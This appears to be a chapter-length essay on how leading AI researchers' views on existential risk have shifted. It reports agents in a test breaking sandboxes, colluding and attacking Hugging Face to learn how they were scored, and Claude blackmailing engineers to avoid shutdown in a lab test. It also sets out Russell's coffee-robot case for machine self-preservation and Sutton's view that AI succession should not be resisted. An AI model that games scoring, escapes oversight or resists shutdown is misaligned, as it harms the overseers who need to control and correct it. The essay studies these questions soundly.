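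Bengio's outlook has varied with his work. In October 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that Bengio had warned that companies racing for dominance could cause human extinction, possibly within ten years, by building machines with "preservation goals" of their own. Three months later, Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". He had been "desperate" in 2023 and had no idea how to fix the problem, but he was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, and increasingly confident that they could do it in a reasonable number of years.

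His optimism was about the engineering. Around the same time, he told Transformer that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and that it was now up to policymakers. For example, he said, language models had become useful to hackers long before anyone had learned to detect and block such use.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI scored the test, and less at stealing the answers. OpenAI called the episode a "warning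 shot".

Bengio wrote in *AI Is at a Turning Point* on 9 September that such incidents were "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Two days later he offered an explanation in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Developers first train a model to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. People wrote those texts in pursuit of their own goals, and the model picks up the patterns. Developers then train it by trial and error, as one trains an animal, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. The rewards stop when training ends, but the model keeps acting as if they were still coming. Bengio says he uses words like "seek" and "try" as shorthand for this mechanism and makes no claim about consciousness.

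A system trained in this way searches for the actions most likely to reach its goal, and a larger system with more training searches better. To predict what it will do, Bengio suggests asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. Because of instrumental convergence, a goal-seeker would likely make some effort to stay in operation and gain control. Several agents with overlapping goals would likely cooperate. On this view, the break-in makes sense because training had rewarded high scores, which gave each agent a reason to learn how the scoring worked, and hundreds of agents with the same reason could get further together.

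He presents this as a set of hypotheses, and the incident supports some of them better than others. It is strong evidence that agents will break rules and work together to reach a goal that nobody set them. It is little evidence of self-preservation, because the agents could have done what they did without fearing for their survival. For evidence of self-preservation, Bengio relies on laboratory tests, such as one in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail the engineers who were about to shut it down. The researchers had set up that scenario to see what the model would do, so it shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it would be.

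The incident also bears on his statement to Ford that these scenarios were incompatible with how people built AI "right now". That was largely true in 2018, when most systems learned from labelled examples and their training did not require them to pursue goals. Then developers began training language models to act in the world. Bengio had thought that things might be different in a few decades, but the change took eight years.

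On 15 September, Bengio told AFP that there was a reason companies were saying "that we're losing control", and that people like him had long expected it. According to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he said the destruction of humanity was possible but "an extreme", and that an AI shutting down a banking system would already be very serious. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as hoaxes the day before. On 16 September, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$216 million). That is 135 times the safety grant Bengio's group received in 2017, when he told the funder that he couldn't make good use of more than $400,000 a year.

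Bengio addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. In the text he published, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called the dangers "real and imminent" and named three: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He acknowledged the suspicion that companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said many independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved. He wanted governments to license the most powerful systems, as they do medicines and aircraft, and to make developers prove to outside experts that a system is safe both before training it and before releasing it.

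After the summer, he was still confident that a technical solution was possible. He told the Council that people could create AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", and that he was working on it. In January he had hoped to finish before the companies' systems became powerful enough to do terrible damage, but the companies were still pressing ahead. On 24 November a CBS News headline quoted him as saying "We're racing towards huge dangers". He had told the Council that the companies said they would slow down if they could. He thought they could, but he advised governments not to rely on them to do so.

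## Yann LeCun and the claim that intelligence brings no wish to dominate

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio. He had worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher, and he joined Facebook in 2013 to set up its AI research group. He saw the same language models arrive as Hinton and Bengio did, but didn't change his mind as they had. Most of the reasons he gives date from 2018 or earlier.

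### What LeCun told Ford

In the interview that Packt Publishing printed, LeCun called human-level AI achievable and inevitable, and said it might take 50 or 100 years. The first obstacle was that nobody knew how to make a machine learn by watching the world, as babies do when they learn that a hidden toy still exists and that a dropped one falls. He thought it would probably be ten years before such a breakthrough had any effect on the real world, and he expected other obstacles after that.

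He also thought people overrated language. He told Ford that the Turing test was too easy to trick and that language was a sort of by-product of intelligence. Orangutans are almost as smart as people and have very good models of the world, he said, yet they have no language. He admitted that his colleagues who worked on language disagreed "vehemently". Someone who believed this in 2018 was unlikely to be very impressed when a machine mastered language four years later.

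When Ford asked about risks, LeCun first dismissed the Terminator scenario. He said the desire to take over the world goes with testosterone, not intelligence, and that American politics offered plenty of examples. Ford objected that Bostrom's argument was about a machine that pursues its assigned goal in a harmful way, without any urge to rule. LeCun found it unrealistic that people smart enough to build human-level AI would start by telling it to make as many paper clips as possible.

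LeCun then made a better argument, that Bostrom's scenarios assume designers write a machine's whole objective function, the quantity it is built to maximize, in advance and get one chance at it. People have some instinctive wants, but they learn much of their behaviour and values, and he saw no reason why a machine couldn't learn values the way children do. He compared worrying about this now to worrying about brakes and safety belts before anyone had invented the engine, which is much harder to invent.

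The comparison with children is hard to reconcile with LeCun's own account of where drives come from. Children respond to upbringing partly because evolution gave them a wish for affection and approval. If machines have no urge to dominate because they never evolved, they also lack the wish for affection and approval, and training has to supply it.

LeCun "absolutely" did not believe in a fast takeoff. He accepted that intelligent machines would help design their successors and so speed up progress. But he thought believers in a fast takeoff ignored friction, and that every physical process eventually levels off, if only because it runs out of resources.

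The simplest equation with this kind of friction gives a logistic curve, in which growth slows as it nears a ceiling. If the ceiling is twice the human level, friction has halved the growth rate by the time machines reach the human level, but if the ceiling is 100 times the human level, friction has cut the rate by only 1%. LeCun is surely right that growth must stop somewhere, but the danger depends on how high the ceiling is, and he gave Ford no estimate of its height.

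LeCun said Musk seemed genuinely worried. He and others had tried to talk Musk out of it, but Musk still would not accept that "Bostrom-style, hard take-off scenarios are not going to happen". LeCun evidently saw the hard takeoff as the core of the warning. A hard takeoff would make the control problem much worse, but the claim that superintelligence, if built, would be hard to control doesn't depend on one.

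### Horns, elephants and orangutans

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the case at greater length in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. In animals, natural selection, not intelligence, supplied the goals by building in instincts to survive and reproduce. They argue that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate "than horns do". People tend to assume that the two go together because, among primates, intelligence happened to help individuals dominate others. AI never went through natural selection, so it doesn't need a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set.

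Their evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance at all.

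Bostrom agrees with the first half of this argument, since his orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal. This separation of intelligence from goals alarmed him but comforted Zador and LeCun. He differs from them on what happens once a machine has a goal. Instrumental convergence would give the machine reasons to seek survival and resources even without instincts, but Zador and LeCun don't mention this in the article.

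Orangutans are also an awkward example, because people have brought them close to extinction even though hardly anyone involved wanted to dominate them. The main cause was the clearing of their forests for timber and palm oil.

The article lists many real dangers, including AI weapons, rising inequality and job losses. It cites a study suggesting that AI might eventually displace 47% of American jobs. Zador and LeCun write that, at worst, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, though under human command. Such a war could easily count as an existential risk, so they reject only the accidental kind.

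### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and an argument broke out in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces it. A commenter named Elliot Olds began by pointing out that people who worry about AI think power and survival are useful for almost any goal, and that he had never seen LeCun address this directly.

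Stuart Russell then offered a proof using a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, chance affects what happens next, and some outcomes earn a reward. In his example, a robot earns its only reward by fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the chance of being switched off, Russell wrote, the best solution includes pressing the button, even if nobody has built in hatred, a love of power or a survival instinct.

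For example, if the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human switches the robot off, the robot earns 0.99 on average by leaving the human alone and 1 by pressing the button.

Bengio asked LeCun what he made of this. Russell had told Vanity Fair that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so any goal gives it a reason to preserve itself. LeCun knew the argument, and Russell had complained in the magazine that people had explained it to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun said he understood it, but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave five replies.

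1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its reason to survive is gone and anyone can turn it off.
2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give such a machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms.
3. They would also need to be incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms later, as education and laws do for people.
4. Even a superintelligent machine has a body that is open to attack, and a virus can kill a person without being intelligent.
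5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The second reply works in the toy model. If the designer subtracts 0.02 for disabling a person, pressing the button earns 0.98 and the robot does better by leaving the human alone.

The first reply holds for a single errand, but people would want a machine like this to keep working. Suppose the robot has to bring coffee every morning for a year, with a 1% chance each day that someone switches it off for good. It can expect to deliver about 96 coffees if it leaves people alone and 365 if it disables them at the start, so the penalty now has to be worth about 270 coffees. A designer can easily set it at a million. But a penalty for disabling people doesn't cover locking the kitchen door or hiding the switch, and the robot can expect to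 deliver more coffee by doing those things.

Zador objected that killing people was unlikely to be the best plan, because they might retaliate. He's right about weak robots. If there is a 5% chance that people destroy the robot for pressing the button, pressing it earns only 0.95. The threat of retaliation stops protecting people once the machine can push that chance below 1%. Zador also argued that an all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives to killing, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

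Russell had still claimed too much in Vanity Fair, since a robot whose only goal is to be switched off has no reason to resist. His model proves that a machine can have a reason to survive that nobody gave it. That was enough to refute LeCun, who, according to Russell, kept saying that machines would have no reason to preserve themselves. The model doesn't show how often this would happen in machines that people would build.

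### Brakes and clicks

After that, the debate was mostly about whether designers would make the mistake. LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. He added that subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in objectives, and argued that if they weren't, orangutans would seek to dominate too. But an orangutan can't make a long plan to gain power, so its behaviour is little evidence of what a machine with that ability would do.

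The AI researcher Francesca Rossi agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to give a coffee robot the ability to kill but not teach it that coffee isn't worth a life. She also said that giving machines human values was a research challenge that was "not easy". Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many such caveats to write down, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

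Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives "all the time". His example was social media systems that choose what to show people to get the most clicks. LeCun, who worked for Facebook, replied that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this confirmed his point. In his view, Facebook had dropped clicks because they were the wrong objective, after building that objective into a system connected to billions of people.

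LeCun thought the story was unremarkable because a company had noticed bad side effects and corrected them. Each side was partly right. Capable engineers did give a very powerful system a bad objective, which weakens the idea that only a fool would do so. They also managed to change it. But the dispute was about machines that might resist a change of objective, which a ranking algorithm can't do.

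LeCun also wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change, which many people consider an existential threat. Nobody had, but he said oil companies had outwitted the rest of humanity while pursuing profit.

Bengio, who moderated the discussion and kept summarising it, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting machines' values right, while Russell wasn't willing to take such a risk with human existence. Neither LeCun nor Zador had given that figure, but it shows how people who agree about machines can still disagree about how much danger to accept. A one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction means an expected loss of nearly eight million lives.

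He then asked LeCun what would happen if an AI became intelligent enough to foil people's attempts to set its objectives. LeCun answered that people could build an equally powerful AI to set them, somewhat like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces fakes, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator learns to detect them. Bengio, whose group had invented the method, replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a judge that doesn't change ends up producing the one thing the judge rates highest. A machine that learns to satisfy an AI overseer may therefore learn the overseer's blind spots.

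LeCun didn't address this. He told Russell that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous, because engineers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to any objective. He wrote that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine.

Near the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives. In his view, they also agreed that people must do so whenever bad effects appear, and that there should be an easy way to do it by training. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people couldn't change.

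By this point LeCun's case depended on people being able to correct a machine after it misbehaves, rather than on the comparison with evolution. He thought machines would be much easier to correct than people because engineers can modify them directly. But an agent with a goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, just as the coffee robot has a reason to protect its off switch. Bengio liked Russell's remedy, a machine that is unsure what people want. He closed the exchange by writing that as agents become more powerful, they find it easier to exploit a badly chosen objective, the damage grows, and people get less time to react.

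Russell had the better logical argument, but LeCun was right that showing a danger in a model without safeguards doesn't show that safeguards will fail. Nobody in the thread could say how likely failure was. Bengio had found that uncertainty tolerable in 2019, but no longer did once he thought human-level AI was near.

### The Munk Debate

LeCun continued to dismiss the risk after ChatGPT's release. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). On 22 June, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat.

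The audience voted before and after the debate. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a forum post comparing the two sides' arguments, reports that 67% initially supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Munk Debates (2023), the organiser, says that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, while the blog Global Nerdy reports a 4% gain for LeCun and Mitchell. LeCun and Mitchell won because the side that gains votes wins, but on either figure more than 60% of the audience still thought AI was an existential threat.

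The result is weak evidence about who had the better arguments. A handful of people could account for a difference of a few points, and an audience that had paid to hear the subject debated was unlikely to represent the public. The motion was also broader than LeCun's dispute with Russell. Someone who expected terrorists to misuse AI could vote for the motion without believing that a machine would ever resist its owners.

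### Why language models did not move him

LeCun accepted the method behind language models, self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict missing parts of its data. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, he says he had advocated it for many years. Language models apply it to text, but he had told Ford that the key was to apply it to video. He thinks text contains too little information about the world, however well a system learns to predict it.

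He supports this with a calculation described in a Chinese news report of 30 November, 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, a token being roughly a word. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which makes 115 terabytes. So a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

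The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A child staring at a wall for an hour receives seven gigabytes and learns very little, because each moment looks like the one before, whereas written text has far less repetition. Children who are blind from birth receive nothing through the optic nerve and still grow up to be as intelligent as other people. They have touch and hearing, and they can act on the world and find out what happens. LeCun may mean that this kind of experience matters, but that is a separate claim from one about the number of bytes.

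Developers also no longer train only on text. LeCun acknowledged this in Seoul on 12 October, when he said that current models learn effectively from text, images and video but lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect. He added that AI can prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with chores that many ten-year-olds can do without training, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). This is a better argument because it concerns what machines can do rather than what they have read. But AI can be dangerous without any physical skill, as it was when agents broke into Hugging Face.

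### What he wants to build instead

LeCun's alternative is the world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change if it takes a particular action. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025, as LeCun prepared to leave Meta, that he thought such systems might take about a decade to mature. He had told Ford in 2018 that the breakthrough would probably take ten years to matter, so his estimate of the remaining wait was about the same seven years later. In both cases, he expected human-level AI to come later.

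LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, had raised more than $1 billion by April 2026. That month, in a talk at Brown University (2026), he said that an industry with hundreds of billions invested was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS".

AMI uses a design called Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026). A program that predicted every pixel of a video would waste most of its computation on unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves. This design instead turns each scene into a compact description, which can omit such details, and then predicts the next description. To plan, it predicts the results of possible actions and picks the action whose result is closest to the goal.

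An early version has worked on real robots. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the summary of a paper on V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from video. The researchers trained
it further on less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then used it to control robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no data. Given a picture of the result they wanted, the model could pick up objects and put them in place. These tasks are simpler than a ten-year-old's chores, but they show that a machine can learn to predict the effects of its actions largely by watching.

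LeCun's current work also makes Russell's argument more relevant. In 2019 LeCun could say that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that pursues an objective and finds new strategies in the real world, but he is now trying to build one. A system that searches through possible futures for the one that best meets its goal is much closer to Russell's coffee robot than a chatbot is. LeCun's answer in the debate was to put safeguards into the objective, and a machine that predicts consequences well could at least predict that an action would hurt someone. But it could also predict that someone was about to switch it off and, by Russell's argument, would then have a reason to prevent it.

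### "Zero concerns"

In January 2026, at Davos, LeCun called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). Six months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When Forlini asked him about that autumn's alarm for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the rogue agents. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed bad design and poor oversight. The agents were meant to be in sandboxes, sealed-off environments for testing software, but he said these were "leaky and horribly designed".

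He may well be right about the sandboxes. But in 2019 he had argued against Russell that anyone clever enough to build powerful machines would include safeguards, and now he was saying that one of the leading laboratories had more or less left them out.

He also said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". OpenAI had given them a test, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. They seem to have been looking for how the test was scored. If that counts as doing what they were asked, an agent can follow its instructions and still do harm that nobody asked for, which is the problem Russell had been trying to explain to him.

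LeCun can reply that the failure did limited damage and that engineers will learn from it. He often compares AI to aircraft. In 2019 he noted that early jetliners lost wings. In Seoul he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building a jet (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). But aircraft became safe partly because regulators won't let a new model carry passengers until its maker has shown that it is airworthy. Hinton and Bengio are now asking for a similar rule for powerful AI. LeCun told Ford that governments should regulate applications such as cars and medicines, but he saw no need to regulate AI itself.

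LeCun spent much of the Fortune interview talking about people. He called effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about AI, "super toxic", said its followers in the laboratories suffered from paranoia, and called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded". These remarks don't address whether a machine would resist correction. He also called Amodei's and Altman's warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable, whereas Ng thinks that companies spread fear because it helps them. LeCun has a financial interest of his own, since he is raising money for an alternative to what those companies sell. But he held these views before he had a company, and he has kept them since leaving Meta.

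LeCun still rejects the conditional claim, as he did in 2018. In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction. He gave two reasons, that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear. The first applies only to today's systems. The second repeats what he told Ford about takeoffs, but he now conceded that although AI mostly replays what people already know, it does so "except" in mathematics and software development. Those are two of the main skills used to build AI, so if machines have moved beyond replaying human knowledge there, friction should slow AI progress less than he supposed in 2018.

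LeCun has always thought that human-level AI will come, but he rejects the view that language models will bring it soon. He still thinks that talk of extinction does more harm than good. In 2019 he said it distracted from real risks, and in 2026 he called it "incredibly destructive" because it terrified the public.

LeCun has changed his view slightly on whether safety work is useful now. He signed the 2015 open letter endorsing such work, but by 2019 he was comparing the debate about controlling autonomous machines to a debate about angels. In Seoul he said that better system architecture and safety engineering could control the risks the agents had exposed. He regards this work as ordinary engineering, not preparation for superintelligence, but he no longer says it has to wait until the technology exists.

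## Other senior researchers who dismissed the risk, and where they stand now

Reporters wrote about Hinton and Bengio because they had changed their minds, so the coverage doesn't show how common such changes were. A better way to find out is to compare what other senior researchers said around the time of Bostrom's book with what they said after ChatGPT. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, has one of the longest records, having argued about the subject in public since 2014. He is also the only dismisser discussed here who ran a poll on it.

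### Etzioni and the calculator

Etzioni had thought about harmful machines twenty years before most of his colleagues. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld published a paper on how to keep software agents from doing damage. They worried, for instance, that an agent told to free up disk space might delete files its owner couldn't replace. A commenter in the forum thread *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* called it one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety, but added that it wasn't about superintelligence. Still, an agent that deletes those files makes the same mistake as Bostrom's paperclip machine, though it has far less power.

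In December 2014 Etzioni replied to Musk and Hawking in an essay excerpted in the University of Washington's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He wrote that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy", and that saying AI will start doing what it wants is like saying a calculator will start making its own calculations. But unlike a calculator, the 1994 agent had a choice about how to do its task of freeing up the disk, so it could do harm while obeying its owner and wanting nothing for itself.

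He also pointed out that the programs of 2014 couldn't pass a fourth-grade science test, but this was a poor guide to the pace of progress. In September 2019 his institute announced a program that answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade science exam.

Khatchadourian, who quoted the "Frankenstein complex" remark in 2015, also reported that Etzioni conceded Bostrom's main point, that the field would one day have to face profound philosophical questions. Etzioni would not rule out that he and his colleagues were wrong about the rate of progress, and said that, as a scientist, he wanted to be shown the evidence.

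### The poll of AAAI fellows

The following March, at Etzioni's request, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for long and significant contributions. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the only question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

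Eighty fellows, or 41%, answered. None of them chose the next 10 years. Six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years and 20 (25%) chose never. Some gave their names, including Hinton, Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig of Google.

Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review that September. The headline was that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he added the 67.5% to the 25% and counted nearly everyone as agreeing with him.

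The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that the poll had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years", and his answer was then used as evidence that he wasn't worried. They suggested that an equally good headline would have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore climate change.

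They were right, and the form of the question adds to the problem. Suppose a fellow thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, with the same chance each year if it hasn't arrived already. Asked for a single date, that fellow would choose "more than 25 years", even though those beliefs imply a 35% chance that it arrives within 25 years. Someone who expects it in the year 2500 would choose the same answer.

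Bostrom's own survey had included a question about harm. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the highly cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. That is better evidence on the point at issue, though only 29 of the 100 people in that group replied.

The confusion between when AI would arrive and whether it was dangerous was not new. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) carried a statement by two advocates of safety research who expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted the research to start because they thought the research would take several decades. A larger survey of machine learning researchers in 2016 did ask about timing and danger separately. The blog Slate Star Codex singled out its question on whether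 Russell's argument for the danger pointed at an important problem, which about 70% said was at least moderately important. It also noted that past research had found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and thinking it dangerous.

In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, defended the use of data, and wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

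### Canaries, and what happened to them

In February 2020 Etzioni named the signs that would change his mind, which few people on either side of this argument have done. His article, also in MIT Technology Review, compared them to the canaries miners carried to detect gas. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists them: machines that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, since passing the full test would come too late to serve as a warning. The article's opening, which a critic reproduced in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, still described Bostrom and Tegmark as warning of a "malevolent" superintelligence, although neither man's argument depends on malice.

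The Winograd schema is an example of a limited Turing test. A program reads that the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, and has to say what "it" is. Researchers at Etzioni's own institute had already reported a score of 90% on the original set in late 2019, before the article came out, though they suspected that quirks in the wording had made it too easy. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they don't go everywhere a human driver can. Whether AI doctors exist depends on what counts as a doctor. Hinton found that machines can now design and run an experiment, but he still had to supply the idea.

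So some of Etzioni's warning signs have appeared, others seem to be appearing, and he has not raised the alarm. In a conversation at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI in October 2020, he compared GPT-3, a language model two generations before the one that impressed Bengio, to the theorem-proving program of the 1950s. He said both did remarkable things but were "just so far short" of true intelligence.

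Looking back on 2023, Etzioni called it "a wake-up call" in GeekWire's *NY Times vs. Microsoft, plus Oren Etzioni on AI*, and said he didn't think anyone had anticipated how quickly and dramatically the technology would arrive. He had lost some of his confidence about dates, but his view of the danger hadn't changed. In June 2023 he told the New York Times that "hypothetical" was a polite word for talk about existential risk. At the Technology Policy Institute's forum in Aspen the same year, he again rejected the idea of an AI with its own will. He called AI a powerful tool, although one that "may be difficult to control".

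That last remark is a real concession, and he still holds both parts of it. In early 2026, after 1.6 million AI agents had joined a social network built for bots, he told an audience near Seattle that the network was a "security nightmare". But he disagreed with the head of Microsoft's AI division, who saw the birth of a new digital species. "These are still tools," he said in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*. "Power tools, but still tools working on our behalf."

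A few months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Etzioni and Tegmark debated the incident in a video for the New York Post. They had appeared together once before, around 2017, when the Seattle radio station KUOW presented both of them as experts with a more optimistic view than Musk's. Etzioni (2026) now called Tegmark a "doomer" in *Etzioni on AI*. They disagreed about whether a rogue AI or human error caused the break-in, but agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that an AI system should get only the access it needs.

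The same incident can involve both rogue AI and human error. In the 1994 example, the owner gives a careless instruction and the agent destroys the files. Etzioni's remedy, limited access, would help with both.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of deep learning, holds a similar combination of views. In June 2023 he said he wasn't that concerned about extinction, "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023). He worried more that people were building systems they couldn't control well. By October 2026 he was warning that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation was not enough (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026). This warning doesn't reverse his earlier view, since deaths from a failed power grid would fall far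 short of extinction.

### The statement of May 2023

The Statement on AI Risk is the closest thing to a record of where the field's researchers stand. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released it on 30 May 2023. Its single 22-word sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, the former student whose worries Bengio had once partly ignored, came up with the idea of a one-sentence statement.

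Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the first day. Hinton and Bengio were among them, but LeCun was not. The signatories eventually included over 100 AI professors. Norvig, who had answered Etzioni's poll, signed it. So did Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Ian Goodfellow, who invented generative adversarial networks in Bengio's group.

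*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie worried that attention to extinction "in the distant future" would keep society from dealing with the harm AI was already doing. Blake Richards and Guillaume Lajoie work at Mila, the institute Bengio founded, so not all of his close colleagues came to share his concern. The paper's objection assumes that the danger is distant, a belief Bengio had just given up. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, answered this kind of complaint by saying that societies can manage several risks at once.

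Signing the statement is poor evidence that a researcher changed their mind, partly because the organisers deliberately kept it short. They did so because the signers disagreed about the nature of the threat and what to do about it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, saw the headlines, and wrote on his blog two days later that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as saying that the risk was worth taking seriously, as pandemics are.

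Goodfellow is among the signers, but his signature, even if sincere, doesn't show that he changed his mind. Showing that would require an earlier statement in which he took a different view.

It is harder to tell whether Eric Horvitz of Microsoft changed his mind. In January 2015 he told an interviewer that he fundamentally did not think people would lose control of intelligent machines, but he signed in 2023. He had also organised the 2009 Asilomar panel on the long-term future of AI. Bart Selman, who organised it with him and also signed in 2023, remembered the general attitude as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Horvitz told Khatchadourian that he held the meeting because preparing for a bad outcome would be useful even if the scenarios were crazy or improbable. He could have signed in 2023 while still holding that view, perhaps having changed his mind only about how likely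 a bad outcome was.

### Accepting the forecast without the alarm

Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Barto, disagrees with Bostrom in a different way, because he never thought superintelligence was far-fetched. In 2015 he gave a 25% chance that AI would arrive by 2030 and a 10% chance that it never would. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he said at the Puerto Rico conference that January that such machines "will not be under our control", and that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". He wanted laws and institutions to make the transition go well, but he thought ordinary humans would inevitably matter less.

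In another talk that year, quoted by Lovely, Sutton imagined that everything failed and AI killed everyone, and asked whether it would be so bad that humans had not been the final form of intelligent life. In July 2023 he said that AI might displace people from existence and that people should not resist the succession. He has since set out his reasoning in four steps: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and in the long run the most intelligent beings gain the most resources and power.

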